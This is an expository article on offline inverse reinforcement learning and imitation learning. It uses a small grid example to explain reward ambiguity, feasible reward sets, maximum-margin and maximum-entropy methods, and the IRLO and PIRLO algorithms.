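# Pitfalls of designing rewards from few demonstrations in offline inverse reinforcement learning and imitation learning

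## How machines learn from demonstrations when no reward is given

Imitation learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program learns a task from recordings of an expert doing it. Engineers use it for robot arms, self-driving cars and language models, mostly because showing a task is often easier than writing a formula that scores it. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) uses highway driving as an example. A driver trades off following distance, speed, choice of lane and distance from the curb. Abbeel and Ng knew how to drive but did not believe they could state the right weights for these factors.

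Reinforcement learning, the usual way to train a program that acts step by step, needs a formula for scoring behavior, called the reward. Without one, a designer has to construct a reward from recorded demonstrations or find a method that doesn't need it. Both get hard when there is only one demonstration and the task has many good solutions.

### States, policies and returns

The standard model is the Markov decision process. At each step the learner is in a state (the angles of a robot's joints, say) and takes an action. The transition rule gives the probability of each next state, which depends only on the current state and action. A policy gives the probability of each action in each state. Running a policy for one episode produces a trajectory, the ordered list of states and actions. A reward function assigns a number to each step, and the return is their sum along the trajectory. Many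 authors reduce later rewards with a discount factor, but a task of fixed and known length doesn't need one, as Murphy (2025) points out in the overview *Reinforcement Learning*.

One more quantity matters a great deal later on. The occupancy of a policy is how often it visits each state, or each state and action. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Imitation Learning as Return Distribution Matching*, define it step by step: d(t, s, a) is the probability that the policy is in state s and takes action a at step t. With r(t, s, a) for the reward, the expected return is

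J = Σ d(t, s, a) · r(t, s, a),

summed over all steps, states and actions. The policy enters this formula only through its occupancy. Two policies with the same occupancy therefore have the same expected return under any reward of this form, including one that nobody has ever written down.

### A grid with six good routes

A three-by-three grid illustrates the definitions. Cells are labeled (column, row), from (1,1) at the bottom left to (3,3) at the top right. The learner starts at (1,1) and makes four moves, each either right, up or wait. Moves are deterministic, and moving into the outer wall has the same effect as waiting. The true return is 1 if the episode ends at (3,3) and 0 otherwise.

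Getting to (3,3) takes two moves right and two moves up, so there is no move to spare and a single wait ruins the episode. Of the 3⁴ = 81 possible sequences of moves, six succeed:

| Moves | Start | After 1 | After 2 | After 3 | End |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| right, right, up, up (demonstrated) | (1,1) | (2,1) | (3,1) | (3,2) | (3,3) |
| right, up, right, up | (1,1) | (2,1) | (2,2) | (3,2) | (3,3) |
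| right, up, up, right | (1,1) | (2,1) | (2,2) | (2,3) | (3,3) |
| up, right, right, up | (1,1) | (1,2) | (2,2) | (3,2) | (3,3) |
| up, right, up, right | (1,1) | (1,2) | (2,2) | (2,3) | (3,3) |
| up, up, right, right | (1,1) | (1,2) | (1,3) | (2,3) | (3,3) |

The learner has one recording of an expert moving right, right, up, up, and is never given the return. An expert who always takes this route is at (3,1) after two moves with probability 1. An expert who picks one of the six routes at random is there with probability 1/6, at (2,2) with probability 2/3 and at (1,3) with probability 1/6. The two experts' occupancies differ a lot, but both experts get a return of 1 every time.

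### A few demonstrations and a lot of unlabelled data

In the offline setting, the learner works from fixed data and cannot run more trials in the environment or ask the expert more questions. This restriction is common where trials are slow, costly or dangerous, as in robotics and healthcare. Murphy stresses that it also prevents the learner from finding out what an action would have done in a state where nobody took it.

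*Optimal Transport for Offline Imitation Learning* (Luo, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) sets up the problem with a small set of expert demonstrations and a large set of trajectories from an arbitrary policy, which include states and actions but no rewards. *Offline Learning from Demonstrations and Unlabeled Experience* (Żołna, Novikov and colleagues, 2020) describes this second kind of data as mixed and unknown in quality. It may come from people steering the robot by hand, from scripted routines or from other programs on the same robot. Even when the behaviour is poor, the data is useful because it records what actions lead to. On the grid, any stored episode that moves right from (2,2) shows that the move ends at (3,2), which the demonstration does not show.

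Demonstrations made up only a small part of the data in experiments by Żołna and colleagues. Each of four tasks with a simulated robot arm had 8,000 episodes, of which between 161 and 298 served as demonstrations. A task with a simulated swimming fish had 200 episodes and a single demonstration. About a quarter of the arm episodes were successful, and each success had a one-in-sixteen chance of becoming a demonstration, so most successes stayed in the unlabelled set alongside the failures.

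Dong, Omori and Ross (2025), in *Minimal Ingredients for Reward Assignment from Expert Demonstrations*, use one demonstration throughout their main offline tests. They treat the highest-scoring trajectory in a benchmark data set as the expert's, then remove the rewards from all the data. This is a sensible way to run a controlled test, but it is probably easier than real use because the unlabelled data are certain to contain behaviour like the expert's, which a factory's old logs may not.

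The word "offline" is sometimes used more loosely. In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024), offline imitation means learning only from logged expert trajectories, while an online learner can ask the expert what to do in the states it reaches itself. In *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Ho and Ermon, 2016), the learner cannot query the expert but can run its policy in the environment during training, so the method is not strictly offline.

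### Three routes from demonstrations to a policy

Behavioural cloning is supervised learning with the state as input and the expert's action as the label. In its usual form, the learner picks the policy that gives the recorded actions the highest probability. On the grid, it learns to go right at (1,1) and (2,1) and up at (3,1) and (3,2), which retraces the demonstration, but it has no data for (2,2). The method's known weakness is that a small error can put the learner in a state the expert never visited, where another error is more likely. In the classical analysis, the lost return can grow with the square of the episode's length. Foster and colleagues showed that, for a deterministic expert, the bound grows only linearly with length if the learner minimises the logarithmic loss and uses one policy for all steps. Under the same conditions, it does not grow with length at all if the total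 return stays within a fixed range. For continuous control, *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) cites evidence that no change to the learning procedure alone can rule out exponential growth of errors. A recent survey, *Physical AI* (2026), warns that low imitation error does not guarantee success once the policy runs. Cloning also cannot make good use of unlabelled data, because it would copy the bad episodes along with the good.

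Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) searches for a reward under which the observed behaviour is optimal or nearly so, then trains a policy on that reward. Ho and Ermon note that this second step is needed because the reward explains the expert's behaviour but does not directly specify how to act, and that it often takes a lot of computation. Many different rewards can explain the same behaviour, so IRL also needs a rule for choosing among them. Offline methods usually assign a reward to every step of the unlabelled data and then run an ordinary offline reinforcement learning algorithm on it. Żołna and colleagues derive the reward from a classifier trained to distinguish expert states from unlabelled ones. Luo and colleagues use a proximity reward, which rises as a state gets closer to those in the demonstration.

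Distribution matching trains a policy until its occupancy, or its distribution over whole trajectories, equals the expert's. Cloning fits the expert's actions in the recorded states, whereas matching, as *SR-Reward* (2025) explains, also requires the learner to visit those states as often as the expert does. Matching is closely related to IRL. Ho and Ermon proved that a certain form of IRL with no restriction on the reward, followed by reinforcement learning, yields exactly the expert's occupancy. Because of this relation, classifications differ. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) counts two primary approaches, cloning and IRL, while Murphy lists matching under its own heading.

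### The expert's reward, behaviour and return

"Learning from the expert" can mean recovering the expert's reward, copying the expert's behaviour, or achieving a return as high as the expert's. These goals are easily confused in papers, but a method can do well on one and badly on another.

Recovering the reward helps when circumstances change. If someone blocks cell (3,1) on the grid, a learner that knows only that (3,3) is rewarded will take one of the five other routes, but one that replays the recorded moves will hit the block on its second move and finish at (2,3), one cell short. Abbeel and Ng had this kind of advantage in mind when they started from the field's presupposition that the reward is the most "transferable definition of the task".

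Reproducing the expert's behaviour, including its habits and mistakes, is a different aim. Foster and colleagues do not assume that their expert is optimal. It also matters how exact the copy has to be. An expert on the grid might choose with equal probability between the routes right-up-right-up and up-right-up-right. A learner that looks only at its present cell can match this expert's occupancy exactly by tossing a coin at (1,1) and again at (2,2), but it will then spend half its episodes on two routes that the expert never takes. This difference is unimportant on the grid, but it matters to Lazzati and Metelli because two drivers or investors with the same average return may take very different risks. They construct a three-step task in which no policy that looks only at the present state can come close to the expert's spread of returns.

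Most of the theory aims for a policy that matches the expert's return, even though the learner cannot see the reward. Abbeel and Ng assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known state features, w · φ(s), with unknown weights w. The expected return of a policy is then w · μ, where μ is the vector of (discounted) feature totals that the policy collects on average. If the learner's μ is within a distance ε of the expert's, their returns differ by at most ε for every weight vector of length one or less. The learner therefore does not need to find the true weights, and Abbeel and Ng acknowledge that their algorithm may never recover the expert's reward. Lazzati and Metelli give a version without features. Since the reward is unknown, they look for a policy that does about as well as the expert under every possible reward, which essentially reduces to bringing the learner's occupancy close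 to the expert's.

The learner needs the expert's feature averages, but a handful of trajectories gives only a rough estimate of them. Abbeel and Ng prove that 2k/(ε(1−γ))² · log(2k/δ) demonstrations are enough, where k is the number of features, γ the discount factor and δ the permitted chance of failure. With 64 features, an error of a tenth of the largest possible return and a 5% chance of failure, that is about 100,000 demonstrations. Far fewer are needed in practice because this is a worst-case figure, but the bound gives no useful guarantee for a single demonstration.

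A learner that matches the expert's occupancy exactly earns the expert's return, but a learner can also earn that return without matching the occupancy. In the grid, a learner that always goes up, up, right, right earns the full return of 1, yet its route shares only the first and last cells with the demonstration, which is about as little overlap as a successful route can have. Knowing the true reward would not help predict which of the six routes the expert takes, because all six are optimal under it.

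Researchers have long worried that copying a demonstration well may not produce a good result. Abbeel and Ng cite a 1997 study by Atkeson and Schaal, in which a robot arm followed a demonstrated trajectory under a reward that penalised the squared deviation from it. Abbeel and Ng accepted this approach for tasks where the goal is to follow the trajectory, but argued that it would not work for highway driving, because the traffic is different each time.

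The same difficulty arises in the grid, even though it has no traffic. An expert who always keeps to the bottom and right-hand edges is certain to produce the recorded route. An expert who has no preference among the six equally good routes produces it one time in six. Likelihood alone therefore favours the fixed habit by six to one, although the task gives no reason to prefer those edges. What can a learner infer about the task from just one of the six routes?

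## Many rewards explain one demonstrated route

One demonstrated route tells us very little about the expert's reward unless we add an assumption about how experts behave. In *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) started from a much easier case, where the learner knows the transition rule and the expert's whole policy, including what the expert would do in states that no recording contains. Even then, many rewards make the policy optimal. They called this degeneracy and treated it as a key issue for all three of their algorithms.

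### When a reward makes a policy optimal

Suppose that the reward R(s) depends only on the state, and let V(s) be the discounted return that the expert collects from s onwards. Taking some action a in s and following the expert afterwards is worth

R(s) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′),

where γ is the discount factor and the sum runs over the possible next states s′. The expert's policy is optimal exactly when no action in any state is worth more than the expert's own. R(s) is the same for every action, so it drops out of the comparison, as Oh shows in the lecture *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. The expert's action must lead, on average, to next states at least as valuable as those that any other action leads to.

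V itself depends on R. If P* is the table of transition probabilities under the expert's policy and I the identity matrix, then V = (I − γP*)⁻¹R. With Pₐ for the table under the policy that always takes action a, the condition of Ng and Russell becomes

(P* − Pₐ)(I − γP*)⁻¹ R ≥ 0 for every action a.

*A Geometric Traversal Algorithm for Reward-Uncertain MDPs* (2012) uses the same result to trace the boundary within which a policy stays optimal. In the paper, the condition is necessary and sufficient for optimality and consists of linear inequalities in the reward. The rewards that satisfy these inequalities for the expert's policy make up the feasible reward set, which contains every reward under which that policy is optimal.

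If R = 0, the left side is zero whatever the expert does, and 0 ≥ 0 holds. The all-zero reward therefore explains every policy in every environment. A constant reward does too, because V is then the same in every state and no action leads to a better one. The inequalities also imply that the sum of two feasible rewards is feasible, so there are many candidates between the trivial rewards and the true one.

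Replacing "at least as valuable" with "more valuable" excludes the zero reward, and *Inverse Reinforcement Learning in a Continuous State Space with Formal Guarantees* (2021) works with a strict condition of this kind. On the grid, however, a strict condition would also exclude the true reward, because going up from (1,1) is as good as going right.

### Three rewards for the same recording

The grid has a fixed length and no randomness, so rewards are easy to check. A reward explains the demonstration if none of the other 80 sequences of moves has a higher return. The three rewards below pass this check.

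The zero reward is always 0. The goal reward is the grid's true return, which is 1 for finishing at (3,3). The copying reward is 0 for taking the action the expert took in the same cell and −1 for any other action, including every action in a cell where the expert never acted.

| Reward | Demonstrated route | Other five successful routes | Best failed episode | Optimal sequences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
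| Zero | 0 | 0 | 0 | 81 |
| Goal | 1 | 1 | 0 | 6 |
| Copying | 0 | −2 to −4 | −1 | 1 |

The copying reward also works outside grids. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022) proves that in any environment, every policy is optimal under some reward, and a deterministic policy can be made the only optimal one. An expert's behaviour, however odd, therefore can't rule out that the expert was maximising some reward.

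The five other successful routes are mistakes under the copying reward but as good as the demonstrated route under the goal reward. The recording is the same in both cases. A hundred more recordings of right, right, up, up would not show which reward is right, because an expert with a habit and an expert with a real preference would both produce them.

The copying reward can also score failures above successes, which the count of optimal sequences doesn't show. An episode of right, right, up, wait ends one cell short of the goal but scores −1, higher than every successful route except the demonstrated one. If (3,1) is blocked, the learner does best under this reward by moving right once and then pushing against the block for the remaining three moves. This earns the maximum reward of 0 because the learner takes the expert's action each time.

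### Changes that make no difference

Some of the ambiguity is harmless, because certain changes to a reward leave the optimal policy unchanged. *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) examines these changes. They include multiplying the reward by a positive number and, in a task with fixed length, adding a constant at every step. Another is potential shaping, which adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′, where Φ, called the potential, can be any function of the state.

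With no discounting, the additions along a four-step episode are

[Φ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + [Φ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + [Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + [Φ(s₄) − Φ(s₃)] = Φ(s₄) − Φ(s₀).

Every intermediate term appears once with a plus and once with a minus, so the sum telescopes. Only the two ends survive.

Let Φ on the grid be minus the number of moves needed to reach (3,3), and set it to zero wherever the episode ends. Then Φ(s₀) = −4 and Φ(s₄) = 0, so each of the 81 returns rises by 4. A successful route now earns 5 and a failed one earns 4, but the rewards are spread differently across the steps. The demonstrated route collects 1, 1, 1 and 2. A learner that waits four times collects nothing for three steps and then 4 on the last. Anyone who inspected only that last step would see what looks like a large reward for standing still.

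The potential has to be reset to zero when an episode ends. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) showed that the starting term can't affect the choice of policy, because no action changes where the episode starts, but the final term can, because actions determine where it ends. If the designer adds the same distance bonus to the zero reward but forgets this reset, the total reward for each episode becomes 4 minus its final distance from (3,3), and only six sequences are optimal instead of 81. The mistake happens to help here, but it does harm in Grześ's counterexample, where one end state has a reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000, and another has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10. The learner then prefers the state with no reward for any discount factor above 10/99.

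Ng and colleagues also proved that any addition to the reward that isn't a potential difference can change the optimal policy in some environment. A designer who doesn't know the transition rule can therefore safely add only potential differences.

Shaping and rescaling describe the same task in another way, but changing the reward in states that the expert never visits can create a different task that still fits the demonstration. For example, if we add a penalty of 10 to the goal reward for each visit to the middle cell (2,2), four of the six good routes are no longer optimal. Only the demonstrated route and its mirror image (up, up, right, right), which avoid that cell, remain optimal.

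### Maximum margin

To select a single reward, Ng and Russell proposed choosing the one that separates the observed policy as far as possible from other policies, which a linear program can find. They also penalised the reward's total absolute size. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* explains that this penalty favours rewards that are zero in most states.

On the grid, suppose the margin is the gap in total reward between the demonstrated route and the next best sequence. Under the goal reward the margin is 0, because five other routes tie with the demonstrated one. Suppose another reward gives 10 for reaching (3,3) and 1 for each step that ends in the bottom-right corner (3,1). The demonstrated route then scores 11, the other five score 10, and no sequence that misses (3,3) scores more than 3. The margin is now 1, so choosing the reward with the larger margin selects this corner reward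 over the goal reward. Like the rewards in the original condition, the corner reward depends only on the cell, but it includes a preference for the corner that nobody had.

Maximum margin planning, which Ratliff, Bagnell and Zinkevich published in 2006, goes further. In the form that Oh gives, the demonstrated path must satisfy

reward(demonstration) + ζ ≥ reward(other path) + loss(other path),

where the loss grows with the difference between the two paths and ζ is slack that the learner may use at a price. If the loss counts cells outside the demonstration, right-up-right-up has to score at least 1 less than the demonstration and up-up-right-right at least 3 less. Both are perfectly good routes. The required penalty comes from how little they resemble the recording.

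Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) raised a similar objection in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They pointed out that the margin method has serious drawbacks when no single reward makes the demonstrated behaviour both optimal and clearly better than every alternative. They were mainly concerned with imperfect demonstrations, but when several solutions are equally good, the true reward does not favour the demonstrated one even if the expert is flawless.

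### Maximum entropy

Ziebart and colleagues replaced the search for a best policy with a probability distribution over whole paths. As with Abbeel and Ng, the reward is a weighted sum of features, here θ · f(ζ), where f(ζ) holds the totals for a path ζ, such as miles of motorway or number of left turns. Among all distributions whose average feature totals equal the expert's, they take the one with the highest entropy, meaning the most evenly spread. For deterministic environments it has the form

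P(ζ | θ) = exp(θ · f(ζ)) / Z(θ),

where Z(θ) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Paths with equal reward get equal probability, and paths with higher reward get exponentially more.

Suppose the only feature on the grid is 1 for an episode that ends at (3,3) and 0 otherwise. Each successful route then has probability e^θ / (6e^θ + 75). This is 1/81 at θ = 0 and about 15% at θ = 5, where the six routes together have probability 92%. As θ grows, each route's probability approaches 1/6 from below. Fitting to one successful demonstration pushes θ up without limit, so in practice a penalty is needed to keep it finite, but the six routes are equally likely at every θ, as they should be.

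This depends entirely on the choice of feature, however. If the learner has one feature per cell, counting visits, and must match the demonstration, then every path must reach (3,3) and the average number of visits to (3,1) must be 1. Only one successful route passes through (3,1), so all the probability goes to the demonstration. The maximum-entropy rule adds no preference beyond the feature totals, but totals from a single recording can already contain a preference. Someone who knew that the corner was irrelevant could leave it out of the features, but this can't be learned from the recording alone.

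Assigning probabilities to whole paths also matters. An older kind of model chooses each action according to the best return still available after it. When the goal reward is weighted heavily, this model picks either move with equal probability at (1,1) and wherever else both moves keep the goal within reach. The demonstrated route and its mirror image each involve two such choices and have probability 1/4, while the four routes through the middle each involve three and have probability 1/8. Ziebart and colleagues use a similar example with three roads to argue that paths with equal rewards should have equal probabilities.

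The main test of the maximum entropy method used GPS records from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, with 22 road features and 7,403 held-out trips. The most likely path under maximum entropy shared 78.8% of its distance with the driver's real route, against 75.3% for maximum margin and 72.4% for a simple fastest-route rule. These differences are modest. Unlike a learner with one demonstrated route, this one had well over a thousand training trips from drivers who took many different roads, so its data included varied routes where the road network allowed them.

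### What entropy regularisation settles

Later work applies the same idea step by step. The expert maximises expected return plus a bonus for the entropy of the policy in each state visited,

E[ Σ γᵗ ( r(sₜ, aₜ) + λH(π(· | sₜ)) ) ],

where H is the entropy and λ > 0, often called the temperature, sets the size of the bonus. Economists had long used an equivalent model under the name of dynamic discrete choice, as Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, proves. There the apparent randomness comes from small shocks to the payoffs that the observer can't see.

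*Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) shows that, with the bonus, each reward has exactly one optimal policy in finite-length tasks with continuous or discrete states. On the grid, the zero reward's one optimal policy is to choose among the three moves at random, so the zero reward now explains only an expert who does that, rather than every expert.

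With λ = 1, the optimal policy satisfies

log π(a | s) = r(s, a) + γE[V(s′)] − V(s),

where V(s) is the best achievable value from s, bonuses included. Solving for the reward gives

r(s, a) = log π(a | s) + V(s) − γE[V(s′)].

An observer who knows π exactly still doesn't know V, and can replace it with any function of the state. Each choice gives a reward that produces the same policy, and any two of these rewards differ by potential shaping. *Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) fully described these rewards for the entropy-regularised problem, and Kang traces the economists' version to Magnac and Thesmar in 2002. For tasks of finite length, *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) states the formula with V equal to zero at the end, the same condition that kept shaping harmless on the grid.

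Behaviour still doesn't determine the scale of the reward and the temperature λ separately, which is why researchers set λ = 1 (van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus, 2026, *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*).

Knowing the reward up to shaping is quite informative. Shaping adds the same amount to all returns from (1,1), so it doesn't change the differences between them. The expert's exact probabilities therefore fix the difference in return between any two of the 81 sequences, which equals the difference in their log probabilities. If the expert uses the six good routes equally often, the learner can infer that their returns are equal, which it couldn't infer from one recording.

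Suppose the expert has no preference but, out of habit, takes the demonstrated route 95% of the time and each of the others 1%. The inferred reward for the demonstrated route will be ln 95, or about 4.6, higher than for each of the others. If the expert always takes the demonstrated route, no finite reward fits, because the theory requires every action to have a positive probability, and an expert who never varies violates that in every cell.

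So the model resolves the tie by assuming that an expert who is indifferent between routes will vary their choice. I think this assumption matters, because people who find one good way of doing something often stick to it.

 

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) points out that any policy that gives every action some probability has a maximum-entropy explanation, but if the expert doesn't choose actions that way, the resulting reward may not be the expert's own. A gap of 4.6 is also measured in units of the temperature λ, so for a very precise expert it may represent a difference too small to matter.

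The simplest choice of V is zero everywhere, which makes the reward log π(a | s), the logarithm of the expert's own policy. On the grid, if the policy gives the demonstrated actions nearly all the probability, this reward is close to 0 for copying the expert and a large negative number for anything else, which is the copying reward on a different scale. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that a standard form of entropy-regularised IRL, when it searches over rewards of this type, is equivalent to fitting the policy by maximum likelihood, which is behavioural cloning. Any advantage of IRL over cloning must come from restrictions on the reward, such as a short list of features.

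*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* shows that using log π as the reward gives the correct difference in value between any two policies, provided that the transition rule and the discount factor stay the same and the expert fits the model. The choice among shaped versions of the reward matters when the environment changes, or when someone wants to interpret the reward as what the expert cares about.

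### Fixing the remaining freedom

Economists usually remove the shaping ambiguity with an anchor action, one action in each state whose reward they already know. In Rust's 1987 study of bus maintenance, the anchor was replacing the engine, which has a known cost. Kang describes how to recover the other rewards in three steps when the anchor's reward is 0. First, the log probability of each action minus that of the anchor gives the difference in their long-run values. The anchor's known reward then gives an equation for V with a single solution. Finally, the formula above uses V to give the reward of every other action.

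Waiting is a suitable anchor on the grid because a wait never earns anything in four moves. With one move left at (3,2), an entropy-regularised expert with a reward of 5 for finishing at (3,3) goes up 98.7% of the time and waits 0.66% of the time. The natural logarithm of the ratio between these probabilities is 5, which equals the reward. But a learner would need about 150 recordings that reach this point to see one wait on average, and the single demonstration contains none.

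Rare anchors are a practical problem elsewhere too, so *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* lets the designer fix a weighted average of the rewards in each state instead of the reward of one action. Other recent papers use a mathematical criterion to choose among the possible rewards. *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) takes the least-squares solution, and *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* looks for rewards that are sparse or have low rank. These criteria produce a definite answer, which is useful for estimation, but identifying the right reward requires outside knowledge.

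The other common restriction is to let the reward depend only on the state. According to Kang, behaviour then determines the reward up to a constant if and only if only constant potentials change the reward by the same amount for every action in each state. Whether this condition holds depends on how the states connect. If the grid task never ends, rewards are discounted and the learner can wait, each cell leads to itself and to its neighbours. A potential that changes the reward equally for every action must then have the same value in a cell and its neighbours. Because these links connect the whole grid, the potential is constant and the condition holds.

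This no longer holds if the agent cannot wait. Every route must then step from (1,1) to either (2,1) or (1,2), and can never return to either cell after leaving it. Adding the same bonus to both cells, with a penalty at the start equal to the bonus's discounted value, therefore changes no decision, so no amount of behaviour would reveal it.

Adversarial IRL (Fu, Luo and Levine, 2017) trains a classifier to tell expert transitions from the learner's, and is designed to separate the reward from the shaping term automatically. Kang finds that it succeeds when the reward depends on states alone, transitions are deterministic, the states are connected in the way just described, and training reaches its exact equilibrium. Cao and colleagues show that observing behavior under the same reward with a second discount factor, or in a sufficiently different environment, can also remove the ambiguity.

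Requiring the reward to depend only on states rules out the copying reward, which depends on actions, but not the corner reward. All of these identification results also assume that the expert's probability of taking each action is known in every relevant state. One recording of right, right, up, up shows a single action in each of four cells and none in the other five.

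## Inferring a reward from the expert's data alone

The identification results above assume that the learner knows how the environment responds to every action. With fixed data, it usually doesn't. On the grid, the learner can reach 18 combinations of cell and move number and has three actions to choose from in each, which makes 54 outcomes to learn, and the demonstration shows four of them.

Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2024), in *Offline Inverse RL*, worked out what a learner in this position can conclude about the reward. Their setting has finitely many states and actions, a fixed number of steps, and an expert who always takes the same action in the same state at the same step. The learner has a set of expert trajectories and a second set from some other policy, which serves as the unlabelled data. The second set may just repeat the expert's trajectories, and in that case the conclusions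 are discouraging.

### Two definitions of the feasible reward set

In 2021, Metelli and colleagues set out to estimate the feasible reward set, keeping Ng and Russell's condition that the expert must be optimal in every state. Lazzati and colleagues require only that no policy has a higher expected return than the expert's from the start of the episode.

The two definitions differ on states that the expert never reaches. Suppose the expert on the grid would wait if placed at (2,2) after two moves. Waiting there would be a mistake under the goal reward, so the goal reward does not satisfy the first definition. It still satisfies the second, because the expert never goes to (2,2) and collects a reward of 1 every time.

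The second definition suits fixed data better. If the expert never enters (2,2), no number of recordings can show what it would do there, so nobody can check the first definition. The learner also has little need to know, since a policy that follows the expert from the start never enters (2,2) either.

Unvisited states still matter because the expert is optimal only if staying on the route is at least as good as leaving it and then acting optimally. To check this, the learner has to know where the other actions lead.

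### When the effects of actions are unknown

*Reward Compatibility* (Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli, 2025) shows why inferring a reward from the expert's data alone fails, using a small example with three states and two steps. In the starting state s₀, the first action leads to s₁. The second action leads to s₂ with probability q and to s₁ otherwise. Everyone in the data takes the first action. The reward is 1 for acting in s₀ or s₂ and 0 for acting in s₁, so the expert collects 1.

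The reward is feasible if q = 0, because nobody can do better than the expert, but not if q = 1, because the second action then brings the total to 2. Even infinitely many recordings of the first action carry no information about q, so no algorithm can learn the feasible set from them.

Lazzati and colleagues therefore replaced the feasible set with two sets that the data do determine. Both are defined using all the transition rules that agree with the data wherever the data contain an action. A reward is certainly feasible (in the "sub-feasible set") if the expert is optimal under all of these rules, and possibly feasible (in the "super-feasible set") if the expert is optimal under at least one. The true feasible set lies between the two because the true transition rule is one of the candidates. Lazzati and colleagues proved that no learnable set comes closer to it from either side. If the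 data contain every action in every state at every step, all three sets coincide.

We can work this out by hand on the grid. The table uses the goal, copying and corner rewards from before, and adds a coin the learner gets for waiting on its first move. The optimum is the highest return any policy can reach, so it depends on what the unrecorded actions do, while the expert's return depends only on its route, which is fully recorded.

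| Reward | Expert's return | Lowest optimum | Highest optimum | Feasible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | 1 | 1 | 1 | certainly |
| Copying | 0 | 0 | 0 | certainly |
| Corner | 11 | 11 | 13 | possibly |
| Goal, plus a coin worth 0.1 | 1 | 1 | 1.1 | possibly |
| Goal, plus a coin worth 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 | no |

The corner reward is feasible on the real grid, but the learner can't be sure of it. The recording doesn't rule out unrecorded moves that could take the learner straight to (3,1), keep it there for two more steps, and then jump to (3,3), for a total of 13.

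The goal reward and the copying reward are both certain, so certainty in this sense doesn't help to choose between them. The possible set doesn't help either, because it includes every reward that depends only on the cell and the step, even a reward for staying away from (3,3). If every unrecorded action had the same effect as the expert's, all policies would follow the recorded route, and the expert would be optimal under any such reward.

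### The coin that the expert leaves behind

The coin worth 0.1 is a perfectly sensible reward. A single wait ruins the episode, so the expert gives up 0.1 in order to collect 1. Yet this reward is not certainly feasible, and Proposition 8.1 of Lazzati and colleagues explains why. If the only data come from a deterministic expert, every certainly feasible reward satisfies

r(s, e) ≥ r(s, a)

in every state s that the expert visits, where e is the expert's action at that step and a is any other action.

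The proof is short. Let V(s′) be the best return available from the next state onwards. If the expert is optimal, then

r(s, a) + E[V(s′) | s, a] ≤ r(s, e) + E[V(s′) | s, e].

The data show where action e leads but not where action a leads. A certainly feasible reward must satisfy the inequality wherever a might lead, including exactly where e does. The two expectations are then equal and cancel, which leaves r(s, a) ≤ r(s, e). Lazzati and colleagues instead consider the case where action a leads to the best possible next state, and they get the same result.

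The coin is a problem if waiting at (1,1) moves the learner to (2,1), as going right does. The learner would then collect the coin, continue along the expert's route and finish with a total of 1.1.

Under a certainly feasible reward, the expert never gives up immediate reward for something better later. In each state on the expert's route, a learner that looked only at the immediate reward could pick the expert's action. Yet such trade-offs are what IRL ought to explain better than behavioural cloning does. Lazzati and colleagues call this a "bitter lesson" and conclude that it moves IRL closer to behavioural cloning, with the same limitations. The goal reward is still certainly feasible because the inequality permits ties, and this reward is 0 for each of the first three moves, whichever action the learner takes.

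Data on other actions loosen the restriction. Proposition 8.2 shows that if the learner knows where a non-expert action leads from a state on the route, and it leads somewhere different from the expert's action, then some certainly feasible reward favours that action over the expert's. Suppose a log shows that waiting on the first move leaves the learner at (1,1). A reward of 1 for being at (2,1) after the first move, plus 0.1 for the coin, is then certainly feasible, because the log rules out collecting both.

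The original coin reward, which gives the 1 only at (3,3), needs more data than this to become certain. After the wait, the learner is at (1,1) with three moves left, and some unrecorded move might still take it straight to the goal. Even if moves have the same effect at every step, the data must contain 15 combinations of cell and action that are missing from the demonstration, including waiting at (1,1).

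*Reward Compatibility* scores each reward by the gap between the optimal return and the expert's return, instead of giving a yes or no. This gap has a best and a worst value over the transition rules that fit the data. For the original coin reward the worst gap is 0.1, so a designer who tolerates gaps of 0.1 can accept it without further data. The same tolerance also admits a reward for the coin alone, with nothing for reaching the goal, under which the expert gives up 0.1 for no reason. Lazzati and colleagues acknowledge that a larger tolerance admits more expressive rewards but also larger errors.

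### IRLO and PIRLO

In practice, the learner has to estimate all this from a limited number of trajectories. Lazzati and colleagues give two algorithms for doing so. One of them, IRLO (Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Offline data), lists the states that the expert visits at each step and the action taken in each. It also lists the actions that occur in the second data set and uses the observed transition frequencies there as estimates of the transition probabilities. It then computes the certain and possible sets from these estimates.

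Both sets can contain infinitely many rewards, so the user submits a candidate reward and the algorithm checks whether it belongs to each. The algorithm works backwards from the last step, computing a highest and a lowest value for each action. If an action never appears in the data, the algorithm computes its highest value by assuming it leads to the best next state, and its lowest by assuming it leads to the worst.

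IRLO treats the observed frequencies as exact, which is risky when there are few observations. It could classify a reward as certain because of one logged wait that happened to turn out badly. PIRLO, the pessimistic version, considers every transition rule within some distance of the frequencies, and this distance shrinks as observations accumulate. For a reward to count as certain, the lowest value of the expert's action across these rules must be at least the highest value of every other action. For it to count as possible, the highest value of the expert's action must be at least the lowest value of every other action.

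This comparison may use one transition rule for the expert's action and a different one for the alternative, though the two can't both be true. Lazzati and colleagues accept the inconsistency because the exact calculation requires solving a hard optimisation problem, and because the shortcut is conservative, since it can only shrink the certain set and enlarge the possible one.

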